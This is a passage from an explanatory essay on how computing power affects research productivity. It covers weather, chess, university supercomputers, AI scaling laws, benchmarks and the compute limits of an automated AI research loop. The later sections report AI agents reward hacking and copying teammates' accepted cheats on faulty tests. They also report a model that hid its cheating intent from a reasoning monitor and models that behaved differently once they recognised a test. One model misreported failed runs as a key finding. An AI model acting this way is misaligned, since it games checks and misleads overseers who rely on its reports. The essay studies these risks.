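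The 88% for chess can include progress that came from better algorithms, so it doesn't measure the computers' share of the credit. Suppose algorithms and computers each contributed half of the progress, and both improved steadily every year. Ratings plotted against computing power would still form a nearly perfect straight line, so computing power would appear to account for almost all of the progress, and the slope would include the algorithms' half. Thompson and colleagues describe their result as covering computing power together with the changes in algorithms that people needed to use it.

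A better test keeps the program fixed and changes only the computing power. The team behind Rosetta@home, a protein-structure project that runs on volunteers' computers, did this by calculating more candidate structures for each protein. For the hardest proteins, ten times the computing power added only 0.3 points out of 100, while the comparison between different programs showed a gain of 6.7 points. The gain for easier proteins was 0.6 to 0.8 points. (The paper's text gives gains of 3% to 8%, but the coefficients in its table, used here, are ten times smaller.) Most of the improvement in protein prediction therefore seems to have come from new methods that could use more computing power, such as neural networks, rather than from running old methods on bigger computers.

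In chess, better programs and faster computers both contributed a lot. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern program running on a single 1994 personal computer would have played at Garry Kasparov's level. IBM needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second to beat him a few years later. Faster hardware also helps, since old chess programs play much better on modern computers. In Go, a new search method in 2006 raised programs to the level of a strong amateur on a small board, and computing power accounts for only about half of the variation in Go programs' ratings.

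The split between gains from hardware and gains from algorithms also varies across the other simulation sciences. Programs for aligning DNA sequences improved about as fast as computers did, while five years of new algorithms for lattice QCD brought gains that would have taken about fifteen years of hardware improvement. Weather forecasting no longer follows NOAA's straight line, because machine-learned models do better on most measures with far less computing per forecast.

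The effects of faster computers and better methods are hard to separate in practice. Researchers rarely develop a method that no available computer can run, and a faster computer often makes a previously useless method practical. A regression on past data measures the combined effect, so it will overestimate the gain from buying computers alone.

### Do universities with supercomputers do more research?

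A lower forecast error is a clear improvement, but most scientists have no single score to improve. Studies of research output usually count papers, grants and doctorates instead.

Apon, Ngo and colleagues (2010), in *High Performance Computing Instrumentation and Research Productivity in U.S. Universities*, studied about 200 American universities. They identified which ones had a supercomputer from the Top500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest computers. Their model compared each university with its own past average. A one-point increase in their measure of a university's presence on the list was associated with $2.4 million more in National Science Foundation (NSF) grants and about 60 more papers in the same year. The effect was not statistically significant after one year, and after two years it was negative, with $3.1 million less in grants and 63 fewer papers. Over all three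 years, the estimates add up to about ten extra papers and $2 million less in grants.

Amy Apon and colleagues concluded that supercomputers lose their value quickly and that universities have to keep investing. Apon directed the Arkansas High Performance Computing Center at the time, according to the University of Arkansas' *Supercomputers Increase Research Competitiveness*.

The timing also fits other explanations. Researchers rarely install a computer, complete a study and publish it within a year. A university that has just won several large grants may spend some of the money on a supercomputer, and its funding would then fall back to normal whatever the machine achieved. The team used student numbers to adjust for grants leading to papers and papers leading to grants, but that doesn't account for why a university bought a supercomputer in a particular year.

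### What history departments reveal

A later study, *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities on Academic Research Output* (Apon, Ngo and colleagues, 2014), compared departments instead of whole universities, in eight disciplines in the academic year 2005–2006. It scored each department on two inputs, the number of academic staff and the average test scores of new graduate students, and two outputs, papers and doctorates. A department with a score of 0.5 produced half of what was possible with its inputs. The table shows the 95% confidence intervals for the average score, corrected for a known bias in the method.

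| Discipline | University on the Top500 list, 2000–2006 | University not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.56–0.61 | 0.19–0.20 |
| Civil engineering | 0.51–0.55 | 0.28–0.30 |
| Physics | 0.81–0.84 | 0.55–0.60 |
| Ecology and evolutionary biology | 0.53–0.56 | 0.53–0.56 |
| Computer science | 0.25–0.28 | 0.35–0.37 |
| Economics | 0.44–0.47 | 0.55–0.58 |
| English | 0.77–0.79 | 0.76–0.78 |
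| History | 0.80–0.82 | 0.77–0.79 |

The large gains were in chemistry, civil engineering and physics, which all use a lot of simulation. Computer science departments did worse at universities with a supercomputer than at those without one. Apon and colleagues wonder whether the machines led computer scientists towards experimental or interdisciplinary work that produces fewer papers, but they have no data on this. A second version of the test did find a gain in ecology.

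The small but statistically significant gain in history is a reason for caution, because few historians needed a supercomputer in 2005. Apon and colleagues mention digitised texts and satellite positioning data as possible uses, but they also say the result may be spurious because the test effectively compared only seven departments with nine. If the gain is real, the most likely explanation is confounding, which means that a third factor affects both computing power and research output. That factor could be wealth, since a university that can afford one of the world's fastest computers can probably also afford a good library and well-paid historians.

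A university's general wealth can't explain all the results in the table, since English departments gained nothing and economics departments did worse. But a university with outstanding chemists has more reason to buy a supercomputer, which would produce a gap in chemistry even if the machine had no effect. The size of the gap also raises doubts, because taken literally it means that supercomputers made chemistry departments almost three times as productive, although many chemists still worked mainly in the laboratory. The study doesn't claim to identify causes. Its contrast between fields suggests that simulation-heavy sciences benefit most, but its numbers don't reliably predict how much a new machine would add.

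### A hundred thousand dollars and 137 papers

Being on the Top500 list says nothing about how much computing a university's researchers actually have. Smith, Gemmill and colleagues (2025), in *Application of the Cyberinfrastructure Production Function Model to R1 Institutions*, therefore asked five large American research universities for the capacity of their computing centres and the pay of the staff who run them. They had between 8 and 25 years of data from each. Combining all five gave this formula for the number of papers a university publishes in a year:

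papers = 1,935 + 0.196 × teraflops + 1,369 × salaries in millions of dollars

By this estimate, another 100 teraflops is associated with about 20 more papers, and another $100,000 in salaries with 137 more. Staff pay accounted for 40% of the variation in papers and computing capacity for 14%. Pay also mattered two to three times as much as capacity for the other outputs, including research spending and doctorates.

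Skilled staff may well be the scarcer resource, since a supercomputer is little use to a chemist who can't run programs on it. But $100,000 pays for roughly one employee, and it is implausible that one more technician leads to 137 more papers a year. Larger universities have larger computing centres and publish more, and all of these numbers grew over time. The formula also treats an extra 100 teraflops as equally valuable in every year. By 2025 one of the five universities had 10,900 teraflops, so another 100 was less than 1% of its capacity, while years earlier the same amount would have been a major expansion. Smith and colleagues leave diminishing returns to future work.

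The NSF supported all three studies and also helps universities buy supercomputers. It therefore has an interest in evidence that such purchases pay off, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

### Eight pounds for every pound

The most quoted monetary estimate is for ARCHER2, a national supercomputer in Edinburgh that has served academic researchers since 2021. Herr (2025), in *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2*, puts its benefits at £4.3 billion over five years, or £8.30 for every £1 of public money. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which had helped pay for the machine, commissioned the evaluation from the consultancy London Economics. The University of Edinburgh, which hosts ARCHER2, announced an "eightfold return" in *Supercomputer delivers £8 for every £1 spent*, without mentioning that the evaluation's 90% range runs from £4.60 to £24.10.

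About 87% of the benefits, or £3.7 billion, are spillovers, meaning gains to companies and the wider economy from academic research. The consultants estimated these gains without observing them directly, and the evaluation stresses how uncertain such estimates are, partly because basic research takes so long to affect the economy.

The £8.30 also reflects the return on research grants, not just on computing. Grants for research that used ARCHER2 made up £412 million of the £512 million in public costs. Without the machine, much of that money would have paid for other research, which would have had its own benefits. Users surveyed also estimated that they could have done 40% of their work on other computers.

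Herr gives a second figure, £5.20 per £1, which leaves out the spillovers and compares the remaining £517 million of benefits with the cost of the machine and its operation. These benefits include the higher earnings of people who learned to use supercomputers, the value of new companies, and what researchers would have paid for commercial cloud computing. If the costs also included the grants, the benefits would only just cover the total.

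The evaluation also estimates what the benefits would have been if Britain had kept its previous machine, ARCHER, which had a fifth of the capacity. Five times the computing power produced 2.9 times the estimated benefits, which suggests diminishing returns, though much milder ones than in weather forecasting. But the consultants had to assume how much each benefit would shrink with a smaller machine, so the comparison doesn't measure how research responds to computing power.

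The US Department of Energy paid for a similar study, IDC's *Economic Model For a Return on Investment Analysis*, which links spending on supercomputers to revenue, profits and jobs. IDC also compiled a long list of success stories. Such a list can show that supercomputers sometimes bring large returns, but not how often they do.

### Do papers measure discovery?

All the university studies treat papers as units of output. In the data that Apon and colleagues used in 2014, the average English department had 369 publications and the average chemistry department 62, so a publication does not represent a fixed amount of knowledge. Comparisons within a single field are fairer, but a paper that opens a new branch of physics still counts as much as the tenth variation on a routine calculation.

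Cheap computing may make this problem worse. A researcher who can run a standard program on a hundred more molecules can write more papers without learning much more. Fewer papers could also be a good sign if a faster computer lets a group attempt one difficult problem instead of five easy ones. Apon and colleagues point out that supercomputers may change which problems researchers choose, but their study did not examine this.

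Smith and colleagues also counted papers in a selected list of high-quality journals. An additional 100 teraflops was associated with 3.6 more such papers, but the relationship was statistically clear at only two of the five universities. Putting a price on papers doesn't solve the problem. The ARCHER2 evaluation values them mostly by the time researchers spent working on them. By that method, a computer that halved the work needed for each paper would also halve the paper's value.

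Measures such as forecast error and the protein score are better because they check predictions against measurements. But they cover only the few questions on which someone scores predictions, and those tend to be questions well suited to computers.

### Cheap computing and expensive ideas

If computing power makes researchers more productive, the past fifty years should have been a golden age. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found the opposite. They start from a simple equation:

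growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Computer chips are their best-known example. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the time of the study this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of more than 18. They found similar declines across a range of industries, products and firms. Across the US economy, the number of researchers has multiplied while productivity growth has fluctuated only a little (Conversable Economist, *Is it getting harder for research to boost productivity*, 2020). Clancy reviews further evidence that each improvement takes increasing effort in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*.

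Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why a constant percentage growth rate should be the benchmark. Doubling a chip's transistor count from 1,000 adds 1,000 transistors, while doubling it from one billion adds a billion. Measured in transistors per researcher, productivity has soared. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but companies still need ever more researchers to keep growing at the same rate.

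Research productivity can fall even when computing power helps research. Suppose every tenfold increase in computing power lets engineers add one percentage point to the efficiency of a solar cell. Going from 10% to 11% raises efficiency by a tenth, but going from 20% to 21% raises it by only a twentieth. If the number of engineers stays the same and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, research productivity halves between the two steps. Computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially to keep the percentage growth in efficiency constant.

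Computing may also have slowed the decline in research productivity. BP's experience is a clear example, even if the exact numbers are doubtful, because the simulations improved while the easy oil was running out. Where simulation speeds up only one stage of the work, Amdahl's law limits how much of the decline it can offset. None of the studies can measure how fast research productivity would have fallen without computers, since there is no comparable economy that didn't use them.

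Forecasters and chess programmers could afford exponentially more computing power because chipmakers kept hiring more researchers to make it cheaper. Thompson and colleagues warn that if chips stop getting cheaper, the cost of each improvement will rise as fast as the computing power it requires. With the methods NOAA used up to 2017, removing another degree from the three-day forecast error would then cost about a thousand times as much.

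## Does AI research have a gap between its experiments and what it wants to know?

An AI researcher who trains a neural network is studying the network itself, while a chemist who runs a DFT calculation is studying equations that approximate a molecule. The AI experiment therefore has no model error of the kind that limits DFT and climate models. If the trained network answers 70% of a set of questions correctly, that score is measured on the real system and needs no physical experiment to confirm it.

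AI research also avoids many of the delays in other fields. QuesTek designed its steel in eight months and then needed years of production trials, but a better training method works as soon as somebody runs it, and a company can copy the finished model to thousands of computers. In this respect AI research is most like the 1953 string experiment, where the question was about the equations themselves. This is the best reason to think the record of the simulation sciences is a poor guide to AI research.

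The argument is right about the experiments but weaker on the conclusions researchers draw from them, which can be wrong even when every program runs perfectly. Researchers test an idea on a small network to learn whether it will help a much larger one. They use test scores to judge how well a model would do somebody's job. They also train models to earn automatic scores, hoping that a high score means the model did what people wanted.

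### From small runs to large ones

The largest training runs take so much computing that a company can do only a few. Researchers therefore try out ideas on small networks and extrapolate with a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to the computing used to train it. For language models, performance usually means the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of unseen text:

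L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers find A and α by fitting the formula to their runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured an α of 0.093 for a modern design. With that value, ten times as much computing cuts the loss above E by about 19%, and cutting it by half takes about 1,700 times as much.

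Extrapolating from small runs has misled AI researchers before. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI studied how to divide a growing computing budget between a larger network and more training text, and recommended putting most of it into the network. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the error to the small size of Kaplan's runs, an incomplete count of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and a setting that should have changed with scale. The two methods are about equally efficient within the range that Kaplan's team tested, so runs of that size could hardly reveal the mistake. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the scale of typical 2023 models, the newer method needs 3.7 times less computing.

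Small runs can also fail to show how good an idea is. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing language models needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most improvements had reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

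The team then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's loss fell faster as computing increased. If the older design has the exponent α₁ and the newer one α₂, the factor by which the newer one saves computing grows with C, the amount the older one would need:

saving ∝ C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the reduction from switching to transformers is a factor of 352. The better recipe and the smaller improvements bring the total to about 3,360, which is within a factor of seven of the earlier estimate. At the smallest scale, all the improvements the team could identify reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 100.

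This evidence is itself an extrapolation from small runs. The networks had at most 29 million parameters, and the result depends strongly on the LSTM's exponent, which better tuning might change. The study also covers only innovations up to 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reason for the pattern: researchers developed methods for large runs because computing budgets were growing. If so, researchers limited to small budgets might find other methods that help at that scale. But a laboratory that ranks ideas by small runs will still underrate some good ones, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could even do worse at small scale and better at large scale.

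Lattice QCD has a similar problem, because physicists compute on coarse grids and extrapolate to zero spacing. They can use theory to work out how the error should shrink, while AI researchers get their exponents by fitting data. But an AI company finds out whether its forecast was right when it eventually trains the large model, whereas physicists can never run a grid with zero spacing.

### From benchmarks to useful work

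A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring the answers. To find out how well benchmark scores carry over to real work, Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, gave models some of its employees' regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored each result by the share of the requirements for human work that it met. At 100%, Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The best models in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results if an employee had submitted it.

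A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the successors of those two. None met the employee standard on any task. The top two, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. This gap is stronger evidence against benchmarks than the failures are, because a benchmark could still rank models correctly if all of them fell short of a professional.

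Some of the mistakes would matter a great deal in an automated research loop. When Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment on other models, Astra allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, a false conclusion even though the program had run as written. Hong and colleagues also found that models tended to prefer their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that has to judge its own experiments.

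The models did better than "none of six" suggests. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, so tasks that models master can drop out of the count. Two Claude models also analysed a data centre as well as Epoch expects a contractor to. Another test, the Remote Labor Index, gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

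Benchmark designers are trying to make their tasks more like real work, with mixed success. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes a benchmark for which bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote tasks from scratch, with irrelevant files to search through. About 90% of the tasks require only a written answer, and the designers used language models to make the tasks harder. It is unclear how well the tasks represent these professionals' daily work.

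Reed (2026) concludes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems improving themselves inside a data centre would mostly get better at benchmarks. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) He argues that AI systems become good at what they practise, and that for most jobs the available text describes the work without recording how anybody did it. The internet has plenty of strategy advice for board games, for example, but a model that has learned to write it may still play badly. More efficient learning would not help where the data do not exist. Simulated practice would not help either, because the simulator would have to represent what customers and competitors want, which they reveal only by what they do.

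One objection is that automated researchers could invent a system that learns so fast on the job that it needs hardly any practice beforehand. Reed replies that these researchers would still need a varied set of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one. He admits that his case is partly a guess, and he makes an exception for programming, where the text is the work itself. That exception covers much of AI research, so the loop could make AI research faster even if its products were still poor at running a company. Even in programming, a score can mislead. Reed cites a finding that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic grading accepts on SWE-bench, a popular benchmark.

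Benchmarks are much like materials screening. GNoME screened crystals for stability because it is easy to calculate, and found 381,000 that were stable according to DFT, but a manufacturer needs a material that is also useful. Feedback comes faster in AI, where a company can release a model and learn from its users within days, while a steelmaker waits years. Careful evaluation still takes people's time, and Hong and colleagues say their evaluation takes more work than most benchmarks do.

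### When a high score comes from cheating

A model can also raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which AI researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding agent might recognise a test's input and return the expected answer without solving the problem. Engineers would call this a failure of validation, because the test runs correctly but no longer measures what its designers wanted to know.

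Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether AI agents pick up reward hacking from one another. The 17 experiments included 20,111 agents and used programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited special code for particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent made the test pass. In many experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled to show whether the system had accepted it. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most.

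| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with the record still empty | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| An accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| A cheat in the record after review by another AI, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, no neighbour cheating | 2% |
| In a network of 256 agents, at least one neighbour cheating | 44% |

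The 33% came largely from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Single agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without that sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

The contrast between 94% and 4% comes from live teams, so some of it may reflect problems that make everyone more likely to cheat. Vaid also ran a more controlled experiment in which he planted the cheats himself. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for the same model, from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for another OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This doesn't settle which company's models are safer, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats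 far more often than an OpenAI model.

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents helped more. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them. Cheating also carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, where 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. This carryover mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

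These percentages do not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary research. Every problem had a test that honest code could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But agents in an automated research loop would also need to build on each other's accepted results, and the experiments show how one bad result can spread that way.

Simulation scientists know a milder form of this problem. Calibrated groundwater models matched old measurements and then failed to predict new ones, and some density functionals gave good energies along with bad densities. Those models fitted their data too well by accident, whereas training can reward an AI system for every flaw it finds in the scoring. An AI system, unlike an aquifer, can also adapt to a check that becomes part of its training, so the check may stop working. Vaid describes an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues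 in which a monitor checked a model's reasoning for signs of cheating. When they added the monitor's verdict to the reward and trained hard enough, the model kept cheating but its reasoning hid the intent.

Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests, which is how CASP checks protein predictions. Hidden tests for a program don't require a new laboratory measurement, but somebody still has to know what a correct answer looks like.

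### Would safety research keep up?

Automation may speed up some kinds of AI research more than others. Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that it will favour research on capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, over research on alignment, which tries to ensure that they do what people intend. Capability researchers can score code and mathematics automatically and train on the results. The best models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the SWE-bench programming benchmark, rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Alignment researchers have few ways to measure whether a system is honest or would accept correction. They also have to decide what the right behaviour is, for example when two people with authority over a system give it conflicting instructions.

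Amdahl's law illustrates how unequal the gains could be. Suppose AI made all work that can be reliably scored ten times faster, and that this work made up 90% of capability research but only half of alignment research. Capability research would then go 5.3 times as fast and alignment research 1.8 times as fast. These shares are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

Another weakness of safety tests is that a model may behave differently when it recognises one. Lermen reports that Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, while measurements inside the network showed signs that it recognised a test in 29%. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed those signals, misaligned behaviour increased modestly.

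People could not read everything and judge it themselves. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents, each writing 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time would get through about 100 million words in that time. They would have to rely on summaries by an AI overseer, and building one they could trust is an unsolved problem in alignment research.

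Capability research has less reliable measures than this argument assumes. Lermen says that models cannot fake high performance on capability tests, but Vaid's agents passed tests without solving the problems, and Epoch's results show that high benchmark scores can overstate how useful a model is at work. Some safety questions do have clear scores. In Vaid's study, for example, a computer could run all 17 experiments, and language models did the blind reading of the agents' code. Lermen himself mentions a benchmark for tools that interpret networks, and Anthropic's automated agents that study how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Researchers from most major AI companies have also argued that reading a model's written reasoning gives people an opportunity to oversee it, though Lermen warns that future systems might reason in forms that people cannot read.

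These replies narrow the difference but don't remove it. A customer soon notices that a program doesn't work, but may never notice that a model misbehaves in rare situations. Alignment researchers can score known kinds of misbehaviour, such as writing special code for a faulty test, much more easily than kinds nobody has thought of.

Weather forecasting and climate science had the same imbalance, since only the forecasters could check their work every day. Alignment researchers have one advantage over climate scientists, which is that they can run the real system thousands of times and look inside it. But the climate's sensitivity stayed much the same during the forty years it took to narrow the range of estimates, whereas AI companies replace their models within months. Evidence that one model is safe may not apply to the next.

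## Would computing power limit an automated AI research loop?

An AI company that automated its research could run many thousands of copies of its best model as researchers, but the copies would share a limited number of chips for their experiments. Sceptics expect the copies to spend most of their time waiting for results. Optimists expect them to need fewer, smaller and better experiments, and think the loop could lead to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves faster and faster without new hardware. Measurements from 2026 are evidence against the most extreme sceptical views, but are compatible with almost all the others.

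### Amdahl's law with some give

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES for short. Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is the compute available for research, and L is the amount of research labour, whether people or AI systems do it. All three are relative to today's levels, so they start at 1. The weight α measures how much compute matters compared with labour, and Davidson sets it at 0.5. ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other and determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

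Suppose ρ is −0.2 and compute stays fixed. With 100 times as much labour, L^ρ is 100^(−0.2), or 0.40. The average of 0.40 and 1 is 0.70, and 0.70^(−5) is 6, so research goes six times as fast. With unlimited labour, L^ρ falls to zero and Y becomes 0.5^(−5), or 32, which is Davidson's cap of about 30 times today's pace. The table shows the speed-up for other values of ρ.

| Research labour | ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) | ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) |
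|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 5.7 | 32 | no limit |

The column for ρ = −1 follows Amdahl's law for a process that spends half its time on compute. At higher values of ρ, researchers can rearrange the work to need less of the scarce input.

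Epoch AI supported its sceptical case with a study of American manufacturing that put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a maximum speed-up of about sixfold. Davidson had heard of economic estimates of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15, which put the cap between twofold and 100-fold. Progress would also slow after reaching the cap, because each new idea is harder to find than the last. The five AI researchers Forethought interviewed also expected compute to limit progress, especially for large experiments.

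### What companies bought when compute got cheaper

Factories may be a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from AI companies' own choices. If compute can easily replace researchers, a company should buy far more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. They therefore fitted this equation to 27 firm-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024:

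ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. The constant differs between companies. The estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, was 2.58, which means that when wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee. If the elasticity is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and a shortage of compute does not put a ceiling on the speed of research.

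But researchers who work on larger models may also need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried using the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, meaning those close in size to the company's largest training runs. To count them, they divided research compute by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

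The two estimates differ because, relative to wages, arithmetic operations became much cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive, as models grew faster than compute got cheaper. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If operations are the real input, that share grew while the price fell, which happens when buyers can easily switch to the cheaper input. If near-frontier experiments are the real input, companies spent more of their money on them even as the price rose, as buyers do when they cannot manage without something.

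The data aren't good enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments is constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate uses better data, but adding training compute to the equation lowered the elasticity from 2.58 to about zero, when it should have stayed the same if the simple version were correct.

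With an elasticity below 1, the feedback loop in their model leads to an explosion only if improving the algorithms by a given percentage gets easier as the algorithms get better. In that case human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

### Ways to need less compute

Davidson thinks compute is easier to replace in AI research than capital is in a factory. The factory estimates mostly come from short periods in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, while an automated loop might change it by a factor of thousands or millions. Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to zero. One explanation is that companies need years to reorganise around a plentiful input. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

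Factory studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers cleverer. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would advance if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median answer was six times. This is a guess by a handful of people, but better judgement about which experiments to run could save compute.

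Davidson's most important technical point is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If new algorithms make training twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that these get bigger as the frontier advances. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments.

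That reply is good but incomplete. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured gain in efficiency came from methods that help more in larger training runs, so progress may have depended on runs getting larger, which would stop if compute were fixed. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that this weakens the case for an explosion, but only slightly, because he thinks companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months and their training runs grow little in that time.

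Researchers can also improve AI by improving its training data rather than its network design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using combinations of the public model recipes and text collections for each year from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. They found that better data had made training 12.0 times more efficient, while better models had made it 3.7 times more efficient. The ten benchmarks they used were fairly easy, and the runs were tiny by the standards of AI companies. Still, AI systems can filter and rewrite text in bulk, although finding out which text works best requires training models.

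Davidson's preferred range for ρ, between −0.2 and 0, rests mainly on his judgement that a cap below 10 is implausible and that even one below 30 is somewhat implausible. He reached that judgement by asking AI researchers and himself what unlimited thinking could achieve, for example by stopping hopeless experiments early or optimising every piece of software. But the sceptics dispute how far such savings go. His overall estimate is a cautious 10% to 40% chance that software alone could produce the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute in less than a year.

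### Counting the AI researchers

By 2026 AI systems were doing enough research for companies to measure it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day at list prices. The sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the October figure at $2,400.

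The agents also needed less help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates from the November report:

| Task | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also varied with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, according to the September report.

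Other measurements support this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates, from ratings by the company's own models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year.

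In the CES formula, all of these figures are about L, the amount of research labour. They show that L is growing quickly, but not how much it can achieve on a fixed number of chips. OpenAI's compute, for example, had also grown a great deal since 2025. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish.

### A doubling at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the pace of progress in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access, but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

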